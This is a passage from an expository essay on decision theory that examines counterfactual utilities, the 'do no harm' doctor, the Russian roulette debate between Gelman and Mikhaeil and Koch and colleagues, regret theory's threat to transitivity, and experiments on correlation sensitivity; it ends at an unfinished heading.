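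Comparisons with lotteries fix the doctor's utilities, just as they fixed the walker's.

Each lottery describes what happens when someone applies a policy to a population. A policy is a rule for choosing decisions, and the population determines how common each kind of patient is. Some lotteries require an oracle policy, such as giving the drug to exactly those patients whom it would save. No doctor could follow this policy, because she can't tell who those patients are. It is still logically possible, unlike the act on which Bob was certain to lose a fair toss, because the outcomes here include what each decision would do to a patient but not the odds the patient faced.

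So the doctor can be as coherent as any other expected utility maximizer. The theorem doesn't tell us whether her utilities are sensible.

### Ignoring counterfactuals, or only their correlation

Koch and colleagues also identify the axiom that the doctor violates, which they call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries if both are certain to involve the same decision and the same case features, and the results of that decision have the same probabilities in both, whatever would have resulted from other decisions.

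Adding this axiom to the other four gives exactly the standard utilities. For example, there could be two outcomes, each occurring with certainty, where the drug fails to save a patient who would have died anyway in one and kills a patient who would have lived without it in the other. The patient takes the drug and dies in both, so the axiom requires indifference between them, and they must have the same utility. The same argument applies to any outcomes that differ only in what a rejected decision would have done. Utility can still depend on the decision itself, for example because the drug is expensive. A stronger axiom rules this out too, so that utility depends only on whether the patient lives.

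A weaker axiom, the irrelevance of counterfactual correlation, allows the agent to care about counterfactual outcomes but not about how they go together. Imagine two towns whose residents all have the same recorded features and all get the drug:

- In Alton, half the patients live either way and half die either way.
- In Burley, the drug saves half the patients and kills the other half.

In both towns, half the patients live with the drug, and half would have lived without it. The axiom therefore requires the doctor to find the towns equally good. She does not, because her average utility is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 in Alton and (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0 in Burley.

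An agent who does satisfy the axiom has an additive utility, which is a sum with one term for each potential outcome:

u(d; y₀, y₁, x) = u₀(d; y₀, x) + u₁(d; y₁, x).

The towns show where the sum comes from. Keep the decision fixed and write u(live, die) for the utility when the patient would live on the standard treatment and die on the drug. Indifference between Alton and Burley means that

u(live, live) + u(die, die) = u(live, die) + u(die, live).

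Rearranging gives u(live, live) − u(die, live) = u(live, die) − u(die, die). So how much it matters whether the patient would live on the standard treatment does not depend on what the drug would do. This is a form of separability between decisions instead of between states. A doctor with an additive utility can still regret a missed opportunity. For example, she might subtract 0.2 whenever the treatment she rejected would have kept the patient alive, whether or not the patient survived.

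### Russian roulette with two guns

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, argue that the doctor's attitude can lead to an absurd choice. In their example, a player has to spin the cylinder of a revolver and fire it at their own head. The player can use the usual six-chamber gun or switch to one with seven chambers. Both guns hold one bullet, so the player should obviously switch, because this lowers the risk of death from 1/6 to 1/7.

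Now treat the six-chamber gun as the standard treatment and the seven-chamber gun as the drug. Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the results of the two guns are independent. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, a paper from 2025 on counterfactuals in a world that may not be deterministic, makes the same assumption in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025)'s own treatment of such cases. The probabilities are then as follows:

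| What would happen | Probability | Advantage of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with either gun | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies with either gun | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |
| Only the seven-chamber gun spares them | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | 0.5 |
| Only the six-chamber gun spares them | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |

The expected advantage of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so keeping the more dangerous gun has the higher expected utility. The two options would tie if the other gun had eleven chambers, and switching would have the higher expected utility only if that gun had twelve or more.

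Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that a utility that depends on unrealised outcomes violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They illustrate this with someone who takes 10% off a lottery's value at each uncertain stage. If $100 has utility 1, a 60% chance of $100 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to this person. A lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives a 20% chance of $100 has the same 60% overall chance of winning, but it is worth only 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.531.

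This person violates the axioms, but the doctor's case is different because she assigns a utility to each complete outcome and takes the ordinary average, without subtracting anything for uncertainty at each stage. Her preferences conflict with the axioms only if we describe outcomes as "lives" and "dies" and leave out what would have happened otherwise, as the next section discusses.

### Averaging before comparing

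Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to give up "first, do no harm" altogether. They suggest that each gun's potential outcome should be a random variable, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed fact about the player, because nothing about the player determines where the bullet will stop. We should therefore find the player's chance of survival with each gun before asking whether switching helps or harms. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, so it is a gain for everyone, worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

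They contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without treatment. The usual antidote fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote fails for the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. Doctors don't know who has which condition and can give only one antidote. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but now particular people would die if given the new antidote and survive if given the old one. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore keep the original calculation here, with its advantage of −1/21.

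The line between the two cases isn't always clear. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed, but the numbers are unrelated to anything that matters about the customers, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat the result as random. They accept that the recommendation depends on such modelling choices, since what counts as harm depends on what we think someone could control.

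### Bail, and the case against the repair

Koch and colleagues reply that the original recommendation can be reasonable in another setting. A judge must either release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail. If the potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6/42 of the arrestees, about 14%, and causes one for 5/42, about 12%. A judge might prefer release because she thinks the harm from coercion matters more than the crimes it prevents.

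This shows that the numbers aren't absurd in themselves, but it is weak evidence that we need counterfactual utility. A judge who simply assigns a disutility to bail would also prefer release if that disutility were more than 1/42 of the value of avoiding a rearrest. Gelman and Mikhaeil could also accept her choice if an arrestee's response to bail is a lasting trait like the genetic conditions. The better reply to the roulette example is that someone who wants to survive doesn't have the doctor's utility function when choosing a gun. We could assign them the wrong utility function even if an expected utility theorem holds.

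Koch and colleagues also object to the repair. The doctor's table tells us what to do when y₀ and y₁ are each 1 (lives) or 0 (dies), but not when they are probabilities. These formulas for the advantage of switching all agree with the table, but they give different results for the guns:

| Formula | With y₀ = 5/6 and y₁ = 6/7 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 if y₁ > y₀, −1 if y₁ < y₀, and 0 if they are equal | 0.5 |
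| 0.5(y₁ − y₀) if y₁ > y₀, and y₁ − y₀ otherwise | 1/84 |
| 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁) | −1/21 |

Gelman and Mikhaeil use the formula that gives 1/84, so their own example isn't ambiguous. But someone who starts from a table of utilities has to choose a formula, and the choice can reverse the recommendation. It also brings in assumptions about how the potential outcomes are related. Using the formula that gives −1/21 has the same effect as assuming they are independent, while using the one that gives 1/84 has the same effect as assuming that anyone who would die with the seven-chamber gun would also die with the six-chamber gun. Under the second assumption, switching to the seven-chamber gun would save 1/42 of players and kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, for an advantage of 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84.

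Another objection is that averaging first can violate independence. Suppose everyone in a town gets the drug, and we assign the town a utility of 0.5 if the drug raises the chance of survival and 0 if it doesn't. A town where the drug saves everyone gets 0.5, while a town where it kills everyone gets 0. Now mix each town with the second, giving the second a weight of 0.6. In the first mixture, the drug saves 40% and kills 60%, so it lowers the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.4, and the mixture gets 0. The second mixture is the town where the drug kills everyone, which also gets 0. Independence requires the first mixture to be preferred to the second, but they have the same utility.

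This counterexample relies on Koch and colleagues' version of the rule. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own formula gives the mixtures −0.2 and −1, so the preference remains. But their formula ranks these towns only by how much the drug raises the chance of survival. When it compares the drug with the standard treatment, it always favours whichever gives the better chance, as a standard utility would. Koch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, when there are two decisions, any such rule makes the same recommendations as some rule that scores each decision by its own average result alone.

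Gelman and Mikhaeil can answer that the asymmetry still matters when patients differ. Suppose the drug raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8 for half the patients and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 for the rest. Average survival rises from 0.70 to 0.75. But if we apply their formula to each group separately, the drug's advantage is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.3) − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.025, so the doctor keeps the standard treatment. The repair therefore applies "do no harm" to differences between kinds of patient but not to differences due to chance, and we have to decide which differences are due to chance. In a May 2026 blog post about the paper by Koch and colleagues, Gelman said he didn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals.

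### What choices reveal within one population

The theorem's uniqueness clause assumes that the agent can compare policies in different populations. A real doctor usually has only one population and can choose only how to treat it. In an appendix, Koch and colleagues ask what we could learn about her utility if we knew how she ranked every policy, including oracle policies, in a single population.

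If we know the population's probabilities, and every combination of potential outcomes and case features has some chance of occurring, her utility is unique only up to the transformation

v(d; y₀, y₁, x) = a·u(d; y₀, y₁, x) + c(y₀, y₁, x),

where a is positive. The constant c can be different for each combination of potential outcomes and features. It makes no difference to her choices because she can't change which kind of patient someone is. She can only decide how to treat them.

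The roulette dispute contains an example. Koch and colleagues write Gelman and Mikhaeil's utility in a form with different levels from the doctor's:

| Kind of patient | Doctor's utilities (standard, drug) | Koch and colleagues' version (standard, drug) | Constant added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| Dies either way | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Only the drug would save them | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0 |
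| The drug would kill them | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |

The drug's advantage for each kind of patient is the same in both versions, so both lead to the same policy in any population. But if everyone gets the standard treatment, the doctor's utilities rank a town where everyone would live with either treatment above one where everyone would die with either. Under the other version, those two towns are equally good, and both are worse than a town where everyone lives but the drug would have killed them. Nobody is likely to have this second set of preferences, but we couldn't rule it out by watching someone prescribe.

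If we don't know the probabilities either, they trade off against utility, as they did in Mr. Smith's bets.

We also can't use constant acts to set the utility levels, as Savage would. An outcome includes the patient's potential outcomes, so no act can give the same outcome to a patient who lives either way and to one the drug would kill. Instead, we have to ask the doctor to rank lotteries that involve different populations.

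Koch and colleagues suggest that such comparisons arise in practice, for example when a budget is large enough to introduce a policy in only one of two cities. But if the official choosing cares about both cities, her choice wouldn't reveal the levels. Both populations exist whichever city she chooses, so the constants for their residents are the same either way, and her choice depends only on where the policy would do more good. To learn the levels, we would need her to compare the cities themselves, or to consider changing what kind of patient someone is, perhaps by curing a genetic condition. And if we modelled the cure as another decision with its own potential outcomes, each longer list of potential outcomes would again have an unknown constant.

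### What a trial can't show

Even if we know the doctor's utility exactly, we still need to know how many patients the drug would save and how many it would kill, and we can't learn that from a trial. In trials in both Alton and Burley, the survival rate would be 50% with the drug and 50% without it. The doctor is indifferent to the drug in Alton, where its advantage is 0, but in Burley its advantage is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25.

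Survival rates do limit how many patients a treatment can help or harm. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give an example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. The treatment must help at least 28% of patients, to account for the difference, and it can't help more than the 49% who recover with it. The share it harms is 28 percentage points lower than the share it helps, so it harms between 0 and 21% of patients. If we apply the doctor's utilities to recovery, the treatment's advantage lies between 0.035 and 0.14, so she should use it even though she can't tell how many patients it harms.

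With the numbers from the bail example, the limits don't determine whether bail or release is better. Bail might prevent a rearrest for as few as 1/42 of arrestees while causing none, or prevent one for 7/42 while causing one for 6/42. On the doctor's utilities, bail's advantage over release is therefore between −5/84 and 1/84. Release is better only if enough people would be rearrested because of bail, and we can't tell from the rearrest rates whether anybody would. Independence is a natural assumption for the guns because the cylinders spin separately, but for arrestees it is a guess about how the same person's responses to bail and to release are related.

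Koch and Imai ask which utilities avoid this problem. They assume that the data come from something like a randomised trial, where, among people with the same recorded features, who got which decision had nothing to do with their potential outcomes, and every decision had some chance. (They write in terms of losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.) They prove that the data determine the difference in expected utility between any two policies exactly when the utility has the form

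u(d; y₀, y₁, x) = h(y₀, y₁, x) + u₀(d; y₀, x) + u₁(d; y₁, x).

The term h can combine the potential outcomes in any way because it doesn't depend on the decision, so it cancels when we compare policies. To determine the expected utility of a single policy as well, we need a utility without h, which leaves the additive utilities described above.

The doctor's utility doesn't have this form. It would have it only if killing a patient counted exactly as much as saving one, and then she would simply choose whichever treatment had the better survival rate. More generally, Koch and Imai show that if there are only two decisions, every utility of this form recommends the same policies as some standard utility. Take the doctor who regrets missed opportunities. Give survival a utility of 1 and subtract r whenever the rejected treatment would have kept the patient alive. Write y for the result of the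 treatment she chose and y′ for the result of the other. Then

y − r·y′ = (1 + r)·y − r·(y + y′).

The sum y + y′ doesn't depend on which treatment she chose, so her regret has the same effect on her choices as valuing survival more.

With three decisions, an additive utility can do something new. Koch and Imai use a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision, or detain them until trial. Suppose a crime costs 10, supervision costs 1 and detention costs 3. The judge also adds 1 if she supervises someone who would have committed no crime if released, and 4 if she detains such a person. Detention prevents all crime, while 30% would commit a crime under supervision. These are the expected costs in two populations:

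| Share who would commit no crime if released | Release | Supervision | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 3 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

She chooses detention in one population and supervision in the other, although each has the same effect on crime in both populations. With a standard utility, her choice between supervision and detention couldn't depend on what would have happened after release. Yet a trial that assigned people to the three decisions would provide all the information she needs, because each term in her utility depends on at most one potential outcome.

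Data can also be enough if we can rule out some combinations of potential outcomes. Koch and Imai show that every counterfactual utility becomes additive if we know that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. But then the doctor's special concern about killing would never apply.

### Should anyone use such a utility?

Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They doubt that a patient has a definite result under a treatment nobody gave. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the universe determines everything that will happen, and even then we could act only on the information we have. Their doubt is close to Hájek's about what Sophie would have seen at the parade. It could undermine applications of the theorem but doesn't affect its proof, since an agent can have consistent preferences about potential outcomes that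 don't exist.

Their ethical objection is that fewer people recover whenever the counterfactual approach recommends a treatment other than the one with the better recovery rate. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, make the same point about deaths. If 4,200 people have the snakebite, the old antidote leaves 700 dead and the new one 600. A doctor who keeps the old antidote avoids killing the 500 people who would survive only with the old one, but she fails to save the 600 who would survive only with the new one.

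The doctor can accept these figures and still think that killing is worse than letting die, so the objection will persuade her only if she agrees that only the number of deaths matters. But the figures do show that following her principle leads to more deaths, and the patients who die may not share it. Koch and colleagues reply that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value, only how to act on their values. This leaves open whether a hospital or a court should adopt the doctor's values for everyone.

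Sarvet and Stensrud also object that we have no direct evidence that the four kinds of patient exist. In a passage quoted by Koch and colleagues, they say that basing social policy on these categories "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics". Additive utilities largely avoid this objection because their expected value depends only on the probability of each result under each decision, which a trial can estimate. The doctor can't avoid it this way, because her principle treats a patient who dies after taking the drug differently depending on whether that patient would have lived without it.

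## What happens when such preferences are judged by actual outcomes alone?

The doctor who counts killing as worse than letting die satisfies every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom if each outcome includes what every treatment would have done. She violates one of the axioms if outcomes include only who lives and who dies. Suppose the drug and the standard treatment have the same odds as the two revolvers, so that of every 42 patients, five live only with the standard treatment and six live only with the drug. The standard treatment saves 35 and the drug saves 36, but the doctor keeps using the standard treatment.

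The observer sees the treatments as lotteries that agree on 41 of 42 tickets, with 35 survivals and six deaths. On the last ticket, the standard treatment gives a death and the drug gives a survival. The doctor prefers survival to death, so independence requires her to prefer the drug. She can answer that the treatments differ for eleven patients, not one. Each is right under their own description of the outcomes. Economists ran into the same problem in the 1980s when they tried to explain Allais's choices by regret.

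### Bell's formula

David Bell, and Graham Loomes with Robert Sugden, published regret theory in 1982. They proposed that people compare the prize they receive with the prize the other option would have paid. Someone who falls behind feels regret, and someone who comes out ahead rejoices. In Bell's version, if y is the prize received and y′ is the prize missed, the utility is

y + f(y − y′), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr).

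The positive number λ determines how fast regret grows. Rejoicing can never add more than 1, but regret has no limit.

Koch and colleagues treat this as a counterfactual utility and show that it produces both of Allais's choices when each option has its own draw and λ is at least 0.003. At 0.003, falling 1,000 pounds behind costs 19, falling 3,000 behind costs 8,102, and falling 4,000 behind costs 162,754. These are the resulting values:

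| Option | Average payout | Expected regret and rejoicing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

In the certain-prize question, someone who gambles has a 20% chance of ending up 3,000 behind the certain option, so the certain 3,000 is better. In the long-odds question, someone who takes the 25% chance of 3,000 has a 15% chance of winning nothing when the other option pays 4,000. That is the largest possible regret, so the chance of 4,000 is better.

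The formula gives the right choices, but the values it assigns are hard to believe. Choosing a free 25% chance of 3,000 pounds comes out as bad as losing 23,664 pounds with nothing to regret. Lowering λ to 0.0024, close to the lowest value that still gives both choices, still leaves that option with a value of about −1,465.

Regret produces these choices only if each option has its own draw. If one draw settles both long-odds options and λ is 0.003, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 746 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 395, so the agent chooses the safer option in both questions.

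### Why independence survives

If outcomes are just sums of money, each option in the long-odds question gives a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the certain-prize question and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Independence therefore requires the same choice in both questions.

On the wider domain, an outcome also includes the decision and the prize the other option would have paid. "Nothing, after choosing the chance of 4,000" and "nothing, after choosing the chance of 3,000" are therefore different outcomes. This means the parts the two mixtures supposedly share are different, so the axiom no longer connects the two questions. Koch and colleagues calculate that, when each option has a separate draw, only a sixteenth of each long-odds option repeats the situation in the certain-prize question. The rest includes cases that can't arise there, such as winning nothing while the other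 option pays 4,000.

The independence axiom still rules out some preferences under this redescription, so it hasn't become irrelevant. If an agent prefers the safer option in one situation and finds the two options equally good in another, independence requires her to prefer the safer option in any mixture of the two situations. The long-odds options form such a mixture when one draw settles both. On tickets 1 to 25 she faces the certain-prize question, and on tickets 26 to 100 both options pay nothing. As long as she doesn't mind which option she was holding when both paid nothing, independence rules out Allais's pattern with a shared draw, and experimenters can test this prediction.

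### Three lotteries in a circle

Regret can also threaten transitivity. Koch and colleagues use three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes and its own draw:

- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three pay 5 on average. Suppose an agent cares only about doing better than she would have with the other option, and gets utility 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. A and B have nine equally likely pairs of prizes. A pays more in five of them: the three in which it pays 9, and the two in which it pays 2 or 4 and B pays 1. B likewise beats C in five of nine pairs, and C beats A in five of nine. So the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

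It seems we can pump money out of her. Suppose she holds B. We offer her A in exchange for B and a small fee, and she accepts. She then pays a second fee to trade A for C, and a third to trade C for B. She now holds B again and has paid three fees.

By her own standards, however, she isn't back where she started. Keeping B when we made the first offer would have given her B rather than A, which has utility 4/9. She ends with B rather than C, which has utility 5/9. If the three fees together cost her less than 1/9 in utility, she has done better than if she had refused the first offer and received no others. On the wider domain, there are six things to rank, since each lottery can have either of two rivals. Three have utility 5/9 and three have utility 4/9, so her ranking contains no cycle.

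This defence shows that her preferences are consistent, but she can still lose money because of them. While she held A rather than B, her utility was 5/9. Our offer of C lowered it to 4/9 if she kept A, so she paid us for C to raise it again. We could repeat this for as long as she had money. Anyone who controls what she is offered can charge her in this way, and she would have reason to pay us to make no more offers.

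The money pump also works only if the agent forgets the lotteries she has turned down. Suppose she instead compares the lottery she holds with both of the others and counts how many she can expect it to beat. A beats B with probability 5/9 and C with probability 4/9, so its expected count is 1. The expected count is also 1 for B and C, so she has no reason to pay for any of the swaps.

### The options on offer or a fixed wider set?

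The forgetful agent considers only the options now on offer. Koch and colleagues call this kind of preference menu-dependent. Besides cycling, such preferences can make a choice depend on options the agent doesn't take. When all three lotteries are available, they tie, so she may take A. If we withdraw B, which she wasn't going to take, she has to switch to C.

A context-dependent utility instead compares every option with a fixed set of lotteries, whether or not they are all available. Each option then has one value, so choices can't cycle, and withdrawing an option that the agent would have rejected doesn't change its choice.

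Independence can still fail if we describe lotteries only by their prizes and chances. An example adapted from Koch and colleagues has three tickets for the same prize: a sure ticket that always wins, an even ticket that wins half the time, and a long shot that wins a quarter of the time. An agent gives the sure ticket utility 1 if the long shot would have lost and 0 if it would have won, perhaps because she would then feel she had been too timid. The even ticket has utility 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and the long shot has utility 5/8 whatever happens. The expected utilities are 3/4 for the sure ticket, 5/8 for the long shot and 1/2 for the even ticket.

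Mixing the sure ticket, at a weight of 1/3, with the long shot, at a weight of 2/3, also gives an even chance of the prize. Since she prefers the sure ticket to the long shot, independence requires her to prefer this mixture to the long shot. But she ranks the even ticket, which gives the same chance of the prize, below the long shot. On the wider domain she doesn't violate independence, because choosing the even ticket isn't the same as sometimes choosing the sure ticket and sometimes the long shot.

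Her ranking also depends on which lotteries are in the fixed set. If we replace the long shot with a ticket that wins three quarters of the time, the sure ticket's expected utility falls to 1/4, below the even ticket's, even if nobody can choose the new ticket. So a context-dependent utility needs some account of which lotteries belong in the set. Koch and colleagues show that such a utility can produce the Allais choices when the set contains all four of Kahneman and Tversky's options. But regret usually concerns what we could have chosen, so it is hard to see why someone answering the certain-prize question would regret missing a prize from a different question.

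### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give a medical version of the cycle, with invented trial results. The patients have latent tuberculosis, and the numbers in brackets rank the possible results from worst (1) to best (6):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
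| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A doctor switches to a new treatment if it would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and everyone else would do worse. The same figures hold for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. So the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

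Whether the three lotteries form a cycle depends on which of their prizes occur together. For example, A would lose to B more often than not if A paid 9 exactly when B paid 1. The last treatment comparison goes against weak antibiotics however the potential outcomes are related. The other two favour the new treatment, but become ties in the extreme case where the patients who would do worst with one treatment would do best with the other.

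Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to the rule's treating benefits of different sizes as equal. In the first comparison, strong antibiotics prevent the deaths of a sixth of the patients. In the second, the benefit of weak antibiotics to a sixth of the patients may be only that they avoid side effects. Sawant and Stensrud would instead assign a utility to each result and average the utilities. Utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, from worst result to best, put strong antibiotics first and no treatment last. Utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order. People can disagree about the utilities, but averaging them never produces a cycle.

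Koch and colleagues reply that each pairwise comparison concerns a different situation, as with the three lotteries. A doctor who can choose among all three treatments should use a utility that depends on all three potential outcomes, and this can't give her cyclic preferences.

The reply defends the theorem, but it doesn't make the rule a good one. A hospital that ran one trial at a time could follow the rule step by step from no treatment to weak antibiotics and leave at least two thirds of its patients worse off than if it had done nothing. Comparing all three treatments together doesn't solve the problem either. If we score each treatment by the number of others it is expected to beat, and assume that the potential outcomes are independent, no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89. This ranking is transitive, but its top option is the only one under which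 anyone dies within the year.

Counting harm more heavily than benefit can remove the cycle but make the recommendation depend on which treatment the doctor starts with. Suppose one patient harmed counts as much as two helped, and the potential outcomes are again independent. A doctor who starts with either no treatment or strong antibiotics then stays with that option.

### When are regret preferences transitive?

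Taking account of how much better or worse each patient does wouldn't be enough to prevent cycles. Bell's formula takes account of the size of every gain and loss, and it can produce them too. To see why, write φ(x, y) for the utility of getting x while the other option pays y, minus the utility of getting y while the other option pays x. The agent chooses between two lotteries by averaging φ over the tickets. Now let one draw from three equally likely tickets settle all three of these lotteries:

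| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | x | y | z |
| Second lottery | y | z | x |
| Third lottery | z | x | y |

The advantage of the first lottery over the second is a third of

φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) + φ(z, x).

The advantage of the second lottery over the third is the same sum in a different order, and so is the advantage of the third over the first. If the sum is positive, the agent's preferences form a cycle: she prefers the first lottery to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If it is negative, all three preferences are reversed, which is also a cycle. She avoids a cycle only if the sum is 0.

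If it is 0 for all prizes, then φ(x, y) = φ(x, z) − φ(y, z). If we keep z fixed and call φ(x, z) the utility of x, the agent compares any two prizes by the difference in their utilities, so she chooses like an ordinary expected utility maximizer. Any regret that affects her choices will therefore lead to a cycle somewhere.

With Bell's formula and prizes of 4,000, 3,000 and 0, the sum is negative. The agent prefers the second lottery to the first because the second pays 4,000 on the third ticket, where the first pays nothing, even though the second pays less on the other two. All three lotteries offer the same prizes with the same chances, so someone who judged them by actual outcomes alone would treat them as one lottery and would have to conclude that the agent strictly prefers it to itself.

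Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, reached this conclusion for a broader class of theories, including ones that don't average the regrets. If an agent's choices are based on regret and don't fit expected utility theory, they must be intransitive. Lanzani (2023), in *Correlation Made Simple*, similarly identifies transitivity as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom that must be relaxed for choices to depend on how the prizes of different options are correlated. Koch and colleagues restate the result for counterfactual utilities. Pairwise choices are transitive for all lotteries, however their prizes are correlated, only if the utility is the sum of a term for the prize received and a term that is the same whichever option the agent chose, and which therefore doesn't affect her choices.

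Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a gap in Bikhchandani and Segal's proof, at the step where an agent must be indifferent between lotteries with the same prizes and chances. That step can be assumed instead of proved, and the three-ticket argument doesn't use it.

The result depends on the assumption that the agent compares prizes ticket by ticket. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, instead consider an agent who compares each prize with everything the other lottery might have paid. If the lotteries have separate draws, such an agent can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility. For example, her preferences may satisfy only the weaker requirement that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both.

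*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) takes the view that a cycle is not a serious fault, and points to arguments that intransitive choices can be reasonable. In *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) describe a model in which an agent's attitude to transitivity can depend on whether lotteries are close together or far apart. Cycles in a laboratory would then not imply cycles in large decisions, such as insurance or investment.

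### Do people respond to how the prizes line up?

Regret theory predicts that people will sometimes change their choice when the prizes of the two options line up differently, even if each option keeps the same prizes and chances. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. But in 1993 Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, one of the theory's inventors, showed that when those experiments lined the prizes up differently, they also changed how many columns of the table a prize appeared in. People tend to give a prize more weight if they see it in several columns, even when its total probability is the same. Starmer and Sugden called this event-splitting. Once they controlled for it, the effect predicted by regret theory was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

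Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting*, found the same flaw in recent tests of salience theory, according to which people pay most attention to the states where the options' payoffs differ most. For choices between two options like these, it makes the same predictions as regret theory. One of their problems offered a 33% chance of 125 or a 34% chance of 120. If one spin of a wheel settles both options, the table needs three columns:

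| | 33% | 66% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer option | 120 | 0 | 120 |

If the options are independent, it needs four:

| | 11% | 22% | 44% | 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer option | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The riskier option might look better in the second table because there is now a chance of missing 125, as regret theory suggests. But it might also look better just because 125 now appears twice, while the safer option still has two 120s and now has two 0s instead of one.

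Loewenfeld and Zheng put such problems to 296 students in Beijing in 2021 and paid each of them for one randomly selected choice. For 149 students, the number of columns changed with the line-up, as in earlier studies. The other 147 always saw five columns, and each prize appeared equally often, with the same probabilities, in both line-ups. The table shows how much more common Allais's pattern became, after subtracting the students who showed the reverse pattern, when the options went from a shared draw to independent ones:

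| Prizes and chances | Columns changed too | Columns stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| First set | +46 percentage points | +11 |
| Second set | +24 | −1 |
| Third set | +28 | −14 |
| All three together | +33 | −1 |

Nearly all of the effect came from the columns. Among the students who always saw five columns, the line-up had the predicted effect in the first set, none in the second and the opposite effect in the third. Between 11% and 16% of these students also showed the pattern with a shared draw, after subtracting those who showed the reverse, although regret theory and independence on the wider domain both rule it out in that case.

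The students also chose between lotteries with the same average and variance, such as a 64% chance of 135 and otherwise 60, against a 64% chance of 81 and otherwise 156. With the columns controlled, 53% chose lotteries of the second kind when the high prizes coincided as far as possible and 51% did when they never coincided, whereas regret theory predicts an increase.

These results count against regret as the explanation of Allais's choices, but not against every explanation that involves unrealised outcomes. Disappointment comes from comparing a prize with the others in the same gamble, so it doesn't depend on how the prizes in different options line up. The experiments also provide no evidence about the hospital director, who values a fair chance rather than a larger prize.

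A later set of experiments found that the line-up affects choices, but in the opposite direction to what regret theory predicts. Loewenfeld (2024) reports this joint work with Zheng in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, and a journal published it as *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026). Loewenfeld and Zheng sorted participants by their pattern of choices. Most didn't respond to the line-up at all, and a consistent minority produced the overall effect. No group behaved as regret theory predicts. Some of the sensitivity came from how the problems were displayed, but deliberate comparison of the prizes had a somewhat larger influence.

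The minority's choices fit people who give a large difference between two prizes less weight than its size would suggest. Among the three lotteries on three tickets, such a person would prefer the first to the second, because it pays more on two tickets out of three. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a further experiment to test whether these people weigh differences in this way or simply favour the option more likely to pay more. Either way, they would also prefer the second lottery to the third and the third to the first, so their preferences would form the same cycle as those of Bell's agent, but in the opposite direction.

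## Does an agent that values worlds it knows are not actual have a utility function?

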